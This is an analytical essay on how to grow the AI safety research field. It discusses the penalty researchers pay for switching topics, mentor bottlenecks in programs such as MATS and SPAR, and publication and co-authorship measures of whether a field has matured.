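People often change topic because their old work is going badly, so those who move might have done worse even if they had stayed. Hill and colleagues therefore studied events that forced or tempted people to move. When a journal retracts a paper, scientists who relied on it sometimes have to find something else to work on, through no fault of their own. Those who moved still did worse. In 2020, scientists from almost every discipline started writing about COVID-19. Papers on the disease did better on average than other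 papers, but the advantage was smaller the further the topic was from their authors' earlier work.

These tests make it unlikely that the whole penalty arises because weaker researchers are more likely to move. It is harder to know how much of the penalty reflects worse science. Established researchers in a field know and cite one another's work, so a good paper by a newcomer may get less attention than it deserves. The preprints of people who moved far were also less likely to reach a journal, but journal reviewers are usually established researchers too, and may undervalue newcomers' work in the same way.

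The measure is also based only on a scientist's previous three years of work, so a physicist who has worked on brain scans for five years no longer counts as moving, however long she took to learn the subject. The penalty therefore mostly describes the first few papers after a move and does not show how good movers eventually become.

### Refugee chemists and American patents

When the Nazis came to power in 1933, they began dismissing Jewish professors, and some of the chemists went to the US. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014) compared US patents from 1920 to 1970 in these émigrés' areas of chemistry with patents in other German chemists' areas. After the émigrés arrived, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' areas relative to the others.

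The émigrés may have found jobs in areas that were about to boom anyway. To avoid this bias, Moser and colleagues used the specialties of all the chemists the Nazis had dismissed to predict which areas would gain émigrés. The Nazis did not choose whom to dismiss based on the prospects of American industry, so this prediction should not have the same bias. Using it, they still estimated a substantial increase in American invention.

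Most of the increase came from inventors new to these areas. The American chemists already in them did not become noticeably more productive. An expert who brings a subject to a new country therefore seems to help mainly by attracting other people to it.

The 31% is an average over nearly four decades, so a funder can't use it to predict results within five years. It is also based on patents, which vary enormously in value, and covers only one discipline, which Germany had led for half a century. Funders can't normally choose from a large group of world-class experts who have just lost their jobs.

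### Newcomers after a star scientist dies

Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied a different way for outsiders to enter a field in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent American life scientists who died while still active, and compared their small research areas with those of similar scientists who lived.

After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the area. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Within about five years, their extra papers had roughly made up for the collaborators' decline.

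Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a living star. The star's allies could also keep newcomers out, for example by sitting on grant panels. The study is good evidence that a dominant group can discourage able people from entering a field. But it is only indirect evidence about recruitment, since nobody paid these newcomers to move and the total number of papers hardly changed. All of the areas were also established, with plenty of results for an outsider to build on.

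### Why recruits can help a field while doing worse themselves

Moving seems to harm scientists in one study and help fields in the other two. Differences in how far people moved explain much of this conflict. The émigrés changed countries but not subjects, so by Hill and colleagues' measure most of them would hardly have pivoted. The scientists who entered a field after a star's death came from neighboring fields, as Myers notes. Hill and colleagues' 2% figure applies to the papers furthest from their authors' earlier work.

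The studies also measure different things. Suppose a small field publishes 20 papers a year and 7% of them, or 1.4, are high-impact. Another 20 papers by researchers from distant fields, at a rate of 2%, would add 0.4. The field does better even though each newcomer does worse. Science as a whole may lose, because the newcomers would have written 1.4 high-impact papers if they had stayed in their old fields.

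Recruiting from distant fields is worthwhile, roughly, only if a high-impact paper in the new field is worth at least three and a half times as much as one in the old, because the newcomers give up about three and a half high-impact papers for each one they produce. Many people who worry about advanced AI would say it is worth far more. They can keep recruiting despite the pivot penalty, but it should lead them to look first for people whose work is already close.

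The remaining difference between the studies is the length of time they cover. Hill and colleagues mostly measure the first papers after a move, Azoulay and colleagues follow fields over several years, and Moser and colleagues follow them for decades. A recruit could suffer the penalty for three years and then be an asset for the next twenty, but if the deadline comes after two years, only the penalty matters.

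In AI safety, how far researchers must move from their own field depends on the problem. A machine learning researcher who starts testing how easily people can get round a model's safeguards may need to learn very little. A security expert who attacks the same safeguards would resemble the émigré chemists, since she would bring tested methods to people who lack them. Working on how to control systems much more capable than people is a long move from any discipline.

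### Which grants and hires have support

| What the funder pays for | Effect | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Grants on a chosen topic, when the applicants already work close to it | More papers, closer to the topic | During the grant, fading after four to five years |
| Grants large enough to move scientists further | A one-standard-deviation move costs about four times the usual funding | Same for the grant; the first papers are likely to be weaker |
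| Doubling a budget in five years | No clear increase in papers | Success rates fell as soon as growth stopped |
| Recruiting experts in the subject itself | 31% more patents by local inventors | Average over nearly four decades |
| Making it easier for outsiders to enter | About 8% more papers from outsiders (indirect evidence) | About five years |

For a funder who wants results within five years, the evidence best supports targeted grants to people in neighboring fields. The NIH evidence suggests she should plan to renew them, because people tend to go back to their old topics when the money stops. AI safety is so small compared with machine learning that a moderate increase in grants probably wouldn't raise pay across the whole discipline of machine learning. But she has to compete with AI companies for the best people, and Goolsbee's result suggests some of her money would go to researchers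 who would have done the work anyway.

A short deadline also changes whom to fund. Freeman and Van Reenen argue that a grant to a younger scientist is worth more than the same grant to an equally able older one, because the younger scientist has more years left to use what she learns. If advanced AI arrives in five years, both have about five years to use what they learn, and the older scientist may already know more.

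That favors senior recruits when time is short, provided they bring expertise the field can use at once, as the wartime physicists did. Over longer horizons, the case for senior recruits depends more on the people they attract. The émigrés Moser and colleagues studied had their effect largely by drawing others into their areas, and these newcomers had to learn the subject before they could add to it.

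## Mentors as a limit on growth

The émigré chemists helped their fields mostly by drawing in newcomers, and somebody had to teach them. AI safety has no shortage of newcomers. MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs them with experienced researchers, had about 2,200 applicants for 120 places in the summer of 2026, according to an unsigned MATS analysis (2026). Even if many of those applicants are good and funders have money for more places, every place takes some of an experienced researcher's time, and experienced researchers take years to train.

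### Why a field may not be able to use more people

The *absorptive capacity* of a field is its ability to make good use of new people, money or knowledge. The term comes from business research, where *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) used it more narrowly for a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. Cohen and Levinthal argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. They cited an experiment in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed. Similarly, a firm that does its own research gets better at using research done elsewhere.

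Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could gain this ability just by hiring. A new engineer may know the science but not how the firm works, who knows what, or which problems matter. Most of this isn't written down, so she learns it on the job from colleagues who know both the science and the firm. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving subject may also lose the ability to judge which developments are important, and so never catch up.

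The theory supports starting AI safety research early, because even research that fails teaches people to recognize better work. But unlike a firm, a field has no managers to decide what to learn. A newcomer to AI safety can read most of the published research and start her own group without asking anyone's permission.

The economist Edith Penrose made a related argument in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). A growing firm needs more managers, and outsiders can't manage it well until they have worked with the existing team. The existing managers therefore have to train the newcomers and plan the expansion while running the business. Their time limits how fast the firm can grow, though not how large it can get. Penrose was describing a single management team, while AI safety has dozens of organizations. A new organization takes up the time of managers elsewhere only if it hires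 them or asks for their help.

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system, observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Suppose four programmers have eight person-months of work left and would finish in two months. They take on four newcomers, each of whom needs one programmer's full attention for a month. No work gets done that month, and all eight people then finish it in another month, no sooner than the original four would have. If training takes six weeks, the project finishes two weeks later than it would have without the newcomers. Brooks added that larger teams spend more time keeping one another informed, since five people form 10 pairs and ten people form 45.

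Brooks called his law an oversimplification, and it applies only near the end of a project. If the same four programmers had 48 person-months of work left, hiring would cut the time from twelve months to seven. Research is also easier to divide than work on an operating system, because two groups studying different safety problems don't need to talk every day. The law is a reasonable warning for someone who expects advanced AI next year, but not for someone who expects it in 2045.

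### A simple model

A few assumptions are enough to show how strongly mentors could limit growth. Suppose each mentor trains *s* people a year, and a share *p* of them become mentors *d* years later. This year's new mentors were trainees *d* years ago, when there were fewer mentors to train them. If the number of mentors grows at a steady rate *g*, there were *e*^(−*gd*) times as many then as now. So

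*g* = *p* · *s* · *e*^(−*g* · *d*)

Because *g* appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial. With illustrative values of *s* = 1, *p* = 0.2 and *d* = 3, a guess of 10% for *g* gives 15% on the right-hand side, so it is too low. A guess of 15% gives 13%, so it is too high. The two sides are equal at about 13%.

| Assumptions (illustrative) | Growth in mentors per year | Years to double |
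|---|---|---|
| *s* = 1, *p* = 0.2, *d* = 3 | 13% | 5.2 |
| Training takes one year instead of three | 17% | 4.1 |
| Twice the share become mentors | 21% | 3.3 |
| Both changes | 30% | 2.3 |

Faster training has a limited effect on growth, which would rise only from 13% to 20% (*p* times *s*) even if trainees became mentors instantly. Doubling the number of trainees per mentor has the same effect as doubling the share who become mentors, but only if the quality of the training holds up. If mentors take twice as many trainees and worse teaching halves the share who become mentors, growth stays the same. The model also assumes that no mentors leave. If 5% leave each year, perhaps for other work at AI companies, growth falls from 13% to about 10%.

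Senior recruits from other fields can become mentors without going through the training. A field with 50 mentors gains about seven a year without such recruits, so adding ten a year would more than double its growth. A field with 500 mentors gains about 67 a year, so the same ten would increase its growth by only about 15%.

Early recruits also have more time to train others. In the model, a senior recruit who arrives today accounts for 2.7 mentors after ten years, counting herself, the people she trains and the people they train. One who arrives five years from now accounts for only 1.4 by the same date. If advanced AI is less than three years away, nobody who starts training today will become a mentor in time, so senior recruits are the only way to add mentors beyond those already in training. The wartime Radiation Laboratory could grow quickly because it hired physicists and engineers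 whom universities had already trained.

### What the training programs show

MATS's first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. Its summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and its summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. From 2022 to 2026, the number of mentors nearly doubled every year on average, many times faster than in the model, while the number of fellows grew by about 40% a year. The number of fellows per mentor fell from more than four to 1.2.

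MATS could grow like this because it did not have to train most of its mentors. They came from Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute, the nonprofit Redwood Research and similar places. MATS was persuading a larger share of the field's experienced researchers to mentor. This can happen quickly, but only while there are more of them to recruit.

MATS doesn't seem to have run out of mentors yet. Ryan Kidd, its co-director, reports in *AI safety undervalues founders* that it accepted every mentor who applied in the summer of 2022 but only 27% for the winter of 2026. Applications were growing by 120% a year from mentors and 80% from fellows, while the number of researchers MATS placed in the field grew by only 25%. It's hard to tell from these figures whether MATS rejected applicants because they weren't good enough, which would mean good mentors are still scarce, or because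 it lacked the staff, money and housing to use them.

Kidd wants the field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years, but at 25% a year it would grow only sixfold. For the number of mentors to grow by 25% a year too, about 44% of trainees in the model would have to become mentors within three years.

Other programs have grown quickly by asking less of each mentor or by doing without them:

| Program | Applicants | Places | Supervision |
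|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | About 2,200 | 120 | At least an hour a week with a mentor, for 10 to 12 weeks |
| SPAR, latest round in 2026 | 6,000 | More than 500 expected | Part-time and remote; mentors give 2–10 hours a week |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 571 | 27 began | A five-week taught course |
| Anthropic Fellows, since early 2025 | Not published | More than 200 | Anthropic researchers, for four months |

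SPAR, a research program, lets its mentors keep their ordinary jobs. It offered more than 80 projects in autumn 2025 and expected to accept over 200 people. By spring 2026 it had more than 130 projects. Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs SPAR, says applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, though many of the extra ones seemed weaker.

SPAR typically looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late PhD student or a MATS fellow. Someone could finish MATS one year and mentor for SPAR the next, which makes *d* one year or less for this kind of mentoring. SPAR's growth suggests that a field can produce supervisors for short, part-time projects quite quickly. It is less clear whether these supervisors can teach people to choose good problems. Kidd said he would bet that SPAR participants have much less research impact on average than MATS fellows. He acknowledged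 that other differences between the programs might distort the comparison, and suggested tracking the results of several training programs over time.

ARENA, a course in the machine learning that safety researchers use, received 571 applications, up from about 370 for its previous round, and 26 people finished it. They estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them almost ten weeks instead of five. A small team of teaching assistants taught all 26, so mentors were not the limit. Four participants complained that the building was too crowded to concentrate in.

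Demand clearly exceeds supply everywhere, but we can't infer from this how many applicants the field could use. People often start with BlueDot Impact's introductory courses and then apply to ARENA, SPAR and MATS, so the same person may be counted in all four totals over a few years.

### Where the trainees go

Programs publish encouraging figures about their alumni. MATS says 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and MATS (2026) gives 80% for those who finished before 2025. Anthropic says over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship and over 35% joined the company full-time. Kairos used an AI agent, with staff checking the results by hand, to find around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after its programs.

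All of these organizations evaluate their own work, and they select people who would probably have done well anyway. Six participants in ARENA's latest course had confirmed jobs in AI safety when it ended, but all six had their offers before it began. ARENA says this openly, but a less careful program could have counted them as successes.

A fairer test would follow applicants who barely got into a program and those who barely missed, as Jacob and Lefgren did with NIH grants. MATS ranks its applicants and keeps a waiting list, so it probably has the data to try this.

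In MATS's alumni survey, 32 of the 123 respondents mentioned gaining better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The analysis concludes that connections and credentials matter more than skills, although skills come first in its own list. People who liked MATS were also more likely to answer. If credentials are most of the benefit, a program could help good applicants find jobs without making the field much more capable. However, mentors do seem to matter to fellows, since 61% of those in an earlier MATS cohort said that at least half the program's value came from their mentor.

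These figures are better evidence of how many people stay in the field than of *p*, the share who become mentors. If all the 75% who stay became mentors within three years, the model would give growth of about 30% a year, which is enough for Kidd's tenfold target but far too little for a hundredfold increase. The true share must be much lower, since many people who stay will never supervise anyone.

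Training may also be getting faster. Kairos used to think its most promising trainees needed one to three years to contribute, and now says five to nine months. It attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, which leads people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. The estimate covers only roughly the top tenth of people in SPAR and the top 30% of people in Kairos's program for university organizers. It also measures the time until someone does useful work, and they may need years more before they can supervise others.

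### What employers say they lack

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Their clearest complaint was a lack of senior researchers who could supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, so employers hire people who need little supervision. A capable beginner may therefore be turned down even when the employer has money to pay her. MATS calls its findings a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of posts on hiring, reached much the same conclusion.

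This helps explain why mentors can be plentiful in training programs but scarce in jobs. A mentor who gives a trainee an hour a week for twelve weeks spends only twelve hours. A junior employee may need several hours a week for a year or more, and the organization suffers if her project goes wrong.

Employers have trouble telling who will need that help. Some told MATS that a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. University references don't help, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers rely on the word of people they trust, so a stranger's best route to a job is to work with one of those people first. MATS suggests that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, which would take them little time and might save employers a lot.

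A few of the larger organizations had enough supervisors to grow, but internal rules on staff numbers stopped them. More mentors or applicants wouldn't help there.

Employers' needs may also change before today's trainees are ready. Most employers now prefer people who can quickly run experiments on existing lines of research. But most of the technical organizations expect people who open up new lines to matter more within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. Interviewees also said that senior engineers get much more from AI tools than juniors, who tend to accept bad code. If so, the tools might make experienced people more valuable without making them less scarce.

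### Founders, managers, jobs or compute

In April 2026 Kairos and the Berkeley research center Constellation argued that the field's main gap is generalists rather than researchers. Generalists run programs, recruit staff, manage projects and start organizations. Kairos and Constellation expected 2,000–2,500 people to go through research fellowships during the year and only about 300 through programs for other roles. Many organizations told them that a research post attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a generalist post may attract hundreds of applicants but no more than five who are qualified.

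The contrast between the fellowships is weaker than it looks. By their own account, a few thousand people do AI safety research and a few hundred do the other work, so both groups are training roughly one newcomer for every person already in the field. The hiring evidence is stronger, but anecdotal. It also fits a shortage of mentors, since an organization that can't supervise beginners will have many good applicants for each research post.

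Mentors and managers can partly replace each other. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes research management as a substantial bottleneck but says a good research manager often doesn't need to be a great researcher. Former project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. They can learn enough about the subject much faster than someone can become a senior scientist, so hiring them relieves mentors of work that doesn't need their scientific judgment.

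MATS already employs research managers, who meet most fellows every week. In a survey from the winter of 2023–24, the median mentor reported getting 10% more done because of them and saving four hours. If mentors used that gain to train 10% more people, growth in the model would rise from 13.4% to 14.3% a year, so research managers are worth having but wouldn't transform the field.

Kidd thinks the main constraints are shortages of founders and training programs. He believes the field gives researchers more status, pay and access to advisers than people who start organizations, so potential founders do something else. He describes his post as a lot of hot takes with less substantiation than he would like, and acknowledges a conflict of interest because he runs such an organization. The others have interests too. Kairos and Constellation made their case for generalists while announcing a program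 to train them, and MATS, which trains researchers, now has a track for founders.

A critic who replied to Kidd's post argued that anyone who only wants the field to grow should join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or another large employer, which can take in plenty of people. The critic thinks this would often do harm, and that the scarce resource is good judgment about which work reduces the danger. He thinks the typical MATS fellow's judgment has worsened over the last few cohorts. Kidd replied that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding test scores had all improved, and that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in 2022 to 4.3% in 2025. The critic answered that a flood of applicants trying to look good is exactly what worries him. They may both be right, since Kidd agrees that many mentors now care more about carrying out experiments than about knowledge of AI safety strategy, though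 he considers this an improvement.

Whether founders or mentors are scarcer partly depends on where a new organization finds its senior staff. A founder who hires three experienced researchers from another nonprofit creates jobs but leaves that nonprofit with less supervision. A founder who hires senior people from other fields, or people a large employer couldn't take on because of staffing limits, adds to the field's total supervision.

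Computing power looks easier to buy, at least for trainees. MATS budgets $24,000 of it for each fellow, more than the $19,200 stipend, and Anthropic spends about $15,000 a month on it per fellow. A funder can pay these large sums without waiting years for people to be trained. Access is harder to buy because, according to MATS's interviewees, only people inside the leading companies can study how to build a safety method into a commercial model without making the model worse at other things. Those companies mostly fill such jobs with engineers they already employ.

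A funder who expects advanced AI within three years would do best to pay for research managers, common evaluations and senior recruits from nearby fields, because all of these can help before a new trainee could become a mentor. If the funder expects it to take ten years or more, the share of trainees who go on to supervise others matters much more. The funder might then pay for long apprenticeships with a few good mentors, even though they would reach fewer people than a large part-time program.

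## Measuring maturity by counts of people and papers

The pessimist expects AI safety to mature too late, so it matters how mature the field already is, not just how many people have gone through programs such as MATS. Snodin and Kinniment answered such questions by reading histories and using their judgment. Another way is to use publication records, which show how many people work on a subject, how much they write and whom they write with.

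### Fields that spread like epidemics

In the 1960s scholars noticed that many fields grow exponentially at first and then level off, so a graph of their authors or papers looks like a stretched S. Others borrowed equations from the study of epidemics, on the theory that ideas pass between people much as viruses do. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, fitted a model of this kind to six fields, including quantum computing and carbon nanotubes. It divides people into *S* possible recruits, *E* trainees, *I* active authors, and a group who no longer publish on the topic. If *N* is everyone together, then each year roughly

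- *β* × *S* × *I* / *N* people start training,
- *κ* × *E* trainees publish for the first time, and
- *γ* × *I* authors stop.

For quantum computing, the best fit was *β* = 3.78, *κ* = 0.41 and *γ* = 1.18. At the start, when nearly everyone is still a possible recruit, an author brings in 3.78 people a year. Each author stays active for 1/1.18 years, or about ten months, and so recruits 3.2 people in all. Each recruit trains for 1/0.41 years, or nearly two and a half years. At these values, the field would at first double about every 16 months, or every 11 months if training took half as long. Faster training had a smaller effect in the model of mentors, where far fewer trainees went on to teach.

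Across the six fields, training took between 1.4 and 5 years, about as long as a doctorate or a postdoc. The fits are very close, but they are weaker evidence for the model than they seem, because it has nine adjustable numbers and the data are cumulative counts of authors, which can only rise and usually rise smoothly. Bettencourt and colleagues predicted that quantum computing would start to level off within five to ten years. Governments and companies have since put billions into it, and it has kept growing.

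They then compared papers with authors, and found that in each field

new papers = *C* × (new authors)^*α*

For carbon nanotubes the exponent *α* was 1.32, so when the number of new authors doubled, the number of new papers grew by a factor of 2.5. Bettencourt and colleagues describe an exponent below 1 as a typical sign of a dying subject, but research on H5N1 bird flu had an exponent of 0.87 while it was growing fast. The exponent can fall below 1 even in a healthy field if author lists get longer as the field grows.

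### When separate groups join up

In the same year, Bettencourt and Kaiser looked for the point at which scattered projects become a field in *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (2008). For each of eight subjects, they drew a network linking people who had written a paper together. A new subject starts as many small clusters. Once researchers share concepts and techniques, they collaborate more widely, and the clusters merge until chains of co-authors connect most authors to one another. A journal published the study the next year as *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009).

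Successful fields also became denser. Each time the number of authors working on cosmic inflation (a theory of the early universe) doubled, links per author rose by 30%. In cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen at room temperature, they did not rise at all. Judged only by its 871 papers, cold fusion would have looked like a modest success, but its 1,637 authors worked in groups that never connected with one another.

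Quantum computing did not become denser until about 1994 or 1995, when new algorithms gave its researchers a common framework. Snodin and Kinniment used histories to date its establishment to 1996. The two methods give similar dates, though for only one field.

*Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) estimates that the groups join at 18 authors for H5N1, 171 for quantum computing and 6,285 for sustainability science. Bettencourt and Kaiser argue that all nine fields they studied approach the merger in the same mathematical way, much as different liquids boil at different temperatures but follow the same laws. They call the evidence suggestive, and a wide range of values fits the data.

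The results also depend on how one searches for papers. The 2008 report counted 604 papers on H5N1 up to 2005, and the 2015 article counted 86,885 up to 2011. For carbon nanotubes, the 2015 count is less than half the 2008 count, even though it covers six more years. The two searches can't have covered the same fields in any useful sense, so the thresholds are probably less exact than they look.

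Bettencourt and Kaiser think the merger is necessary for a successful field but probably not sufficient. In AI research, this test may be too easy to pass. AI companies publish papers with 100 authors, and one such paper links 4,950 pairs of authors. It could connect a dozen groups even if they disagree with one another.

### Stages, journals and textbooks

In *The Route to Normal Science* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn treated agreement as the sign of a mature science. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many theories of electricity as important experimenters, and each experimenter had to argue for his own foundations. Benjamin Franklin's theory then explained nearly all the known effects, including the puzzling behavior of the Leyden jar, a device that stored electric charge. Later researchers could take the theory for granted and spend their time on more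 precise work. Kuhn called such an achievement a *paradigm*, and noticed that a group usually gained specialist journals, societies and a place in the curriculum when it first accepted one.

Kuhn made two exceptions. The pattern does not hold for fields such as medicine and law, which exist to serve an outside need, as AI safety does. And by his time journals and societies had become prestigious in themselves, so people might found them without agreeing on anything. AI safety has several of these outward signs. The University of California, Berkeley, has had a research center since 2016 and Stanford since 2018, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published a textbook in 2024. Because a funder can pay for all of these, they are better evidence that the field has money than that its researchers agree.

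*Four Stages of Science* (2009), a post on the physicist's blog Backreaction, summarizes Alex Shneider's division of the life of a science into four stages. Scientists first introduce a new subject and a language for it, then develop its main techniques, then use them to produce most of the useful knowledge, and finally organize, teach and apply what they know. The blogger objects that it makes more sense to assign stages to projects than to whole sciences. If she is right, AI safety is at several stages at once, since some people are still working out what it would mean for a machine to have a goal while others run standard tests on each new model.

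She adds that a field can get stuck at any stage. People and money attract each other, which can produce something like an economic bubble. The number of people in a field is then a poor measure of its promise.

### Very large fields

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected readers facing too many papers to fall back on the famous ones, and new ideas to crowd one another out. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The list of the 50 most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in large fields.

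They call a paper disruptive if later researchers tend to cite it without citing the older work it drew on. The last column below shows their percentages multiplied by the size of the field.

| Papers published in the field that year | Share that are disruptive | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
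| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

A field that publishes a hundred times as many papers therefore gets only about seven times as many highly disruptive ones.

The cause of this pattern is uncertain. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, consider whether a field's age explains it. In this explanation, a young field tries many approaches until it finds a fruitful one, which then stays central and helps the field grow. They find that size has an effect beyond the passage of time, but can't rule out the explanation. A stable set of central papers could even be a sign of maturity, since one would expect it when researchers agree on their problems and methods.

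### Safety papers at three conferences

In 2026 a small team used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. Based on each paper's title and abstract, the model sorted them into AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

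| Year | Papers on AI safety | As a share of the total | Total the conferences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

The share is a better guide than the count, because the conferences grew more than fourfold between 2019 and 2025. The three conferences have similar shares, so the missing one probably doesn't distort the 2026 figure much.

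The number of safety papers nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2024. Training beginners could not have produced that growth if training takes between 1.4 and 5 years. Most of the new authors were probably machine learning researchers who already had the skills and, after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, had language models to study. Carbon nanotube research started similarly. Bettencourt and colleagues estimated that about 500 people were ready to contribute at the start because they already worked on related forms of carbon.

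The number of safety papers depends on which topics count as safety. The team included 657 papers on interpretability and 457 on training models to follow people's wishes, which companies also want because it makes products more useful. But it found only 34 papers on models that scheme or deceive, and 9 on control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. The team admits that the boundaries are fuzzy. Researchers who want a paper accepted also have more reason to mention safety in the abstract now than in 2019.

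These totals also leave out preprints, workshop papers, company reports and forum posts, where much safety research appears. They therefore measure how far AI safety has entered mainstream machine learning, but are a poor measure of the field's total size.

The team also searched the full texts for links to dedicated safety organizations, training programs and funders. It found them in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 it could retrieve from 2026. The search misses perhaps a tenth of the links, but including them would barely change the 2026 share of 16%. Papers with such links rose thirtyfold, while papers without them rose from 4 to about 800.

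### A network with a gap in it

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software. Some of them think talk of extinction distracts from those harms, and some engineers find the ethicists' recommendations too vague to implement. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Safety specialists collaborated with one another 73.5% of the time.

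A few people connect the two sides. About 5% of the papers provide more than 85% of the links between them. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations between authors on the same side rose to 91%.

The split between safety and ethics may be less severe than this sounds, because more than half of the authors with at least two papers (2,328 of 4,564) had used terms from both camps. The split also doesn't tell us whether safety researchers have merged into one group. If they haven't, a lack of people is probably not the reason. The data contain 1,233 authors with at least two papers and no ethics terms, and seven of Bettencourt and Kaiser's nine fields had fewer authors than that when their groups merged.

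### How many people work on it

The estimate that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in 2025 comes from lists of 70 technical and 45 non-technical organizations. The author found the organizations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's staff from its website. About 600 worked on technical safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work, compared with 300 and 100 in 2022. A curve fitted to data since 2010 shows technical staff growing by 21% a year and the number of technical organizations by 24%. The whole field grew by about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025, though some of that growth may come from a more thorough search for the later estimate.

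One reader thought the latest points looked like the top of an S-curve. The author replied that he had made the lists in September, before all of that year's organizations existed. Without later data, nobody can tell whether the field is leveling off or the year's count is just incomplete.

Several readers thought the total too low. A member of the Berkeley center pointed out that the lists cover only people at organizations known for AI safety, and that many others do the same work in ordinary university departments. The lists included 10 people from his group, where he would have counted 18, and left out many Chinese groups. Another reader knew of dozens of missing organizations.

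The lists also overcount some groups. One nonprofit appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The lists include 25 people at a Cambridge center, but a researcher there said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned advanced AI.

Publication records suggest the undercount is much larger. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose about fifteenfold, while the estimated technical staff only doubled. Roytburg and Miller count 9,634 authors whose papers were purely about safety, though most of them wrote only one. In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation put the number of AI safety researchers at a few thousand. The figure of 1,100 is best read as the number of staff at dedicated organizations, and a few thousand as the number of people who do a substantial amount of safety research.

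### Is AI safety self-sustaining?

If AI safety includes all the work that the conference count includes, it passes Snodin and Kinniment's tests of diverse money and many research groups. If every organization and funder on the team's list had closed and none of the 150 linked papers had appeared in 2026, about 800 papers would have remained, more than the total for all of 2025. Universities, companies and governments in many countries pay for this research. The field probably reached that threshold around 2024, 24 years after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded and 9 years after the first large grants.

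AI safety does much worse on Snodin and Kinniment's other test, identity. Researchers who study how to stop people from tricking a chatbot and those who study how to control a superhuman machine share conferences and methods, but they often disagree about what the main problem is. Snodin and Kinniment did not require complete agreement, and researchers in many established sciences quarrel too, so this seems a reason to hedge the verdict rather than reverse it.

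Defined narrowly as work on catastrophes from advanced AI, the field has a clear identity but much less secure funding. Conference authors credited the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 120 safety papers, and the next philanthropic funder in 10. Only about a fifth of the people on the lists of organizations work for large AI companies or government bodies. Many of the rest work for nonprofits that would shrink or close if one or two donors stopped giving. Companies and governments pay for a growing share of this work, but a company can cut its safety team at short notice. The narrow field is probably not yet self-sustaining, and the odds from the ten technology fields, about one in eight by 2030, are still a reasonable starting point for it.

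The pessimist can therefore no longer argue that AI safety in the broad sense will take too long to become established, though she can still argue that the part she cares about is not established and that neither that part nor the broader field is mature.

### A field that drifts

Even if all these numbers are right, a field can support itself while drifting from its original purpose. Nanotechnology did roughly that. People who hoped to build objects atom by atom did much to make the word famous, but when the US government began its national program in 2000, most of the money went to chemists and materials scientists with other aims. Bettencourt and Kaiser count 521,075 nanotechnology papers by 2010, but Snodin and Kinniment judge that the field devoted to building things atom by atom never became self-sustaining.

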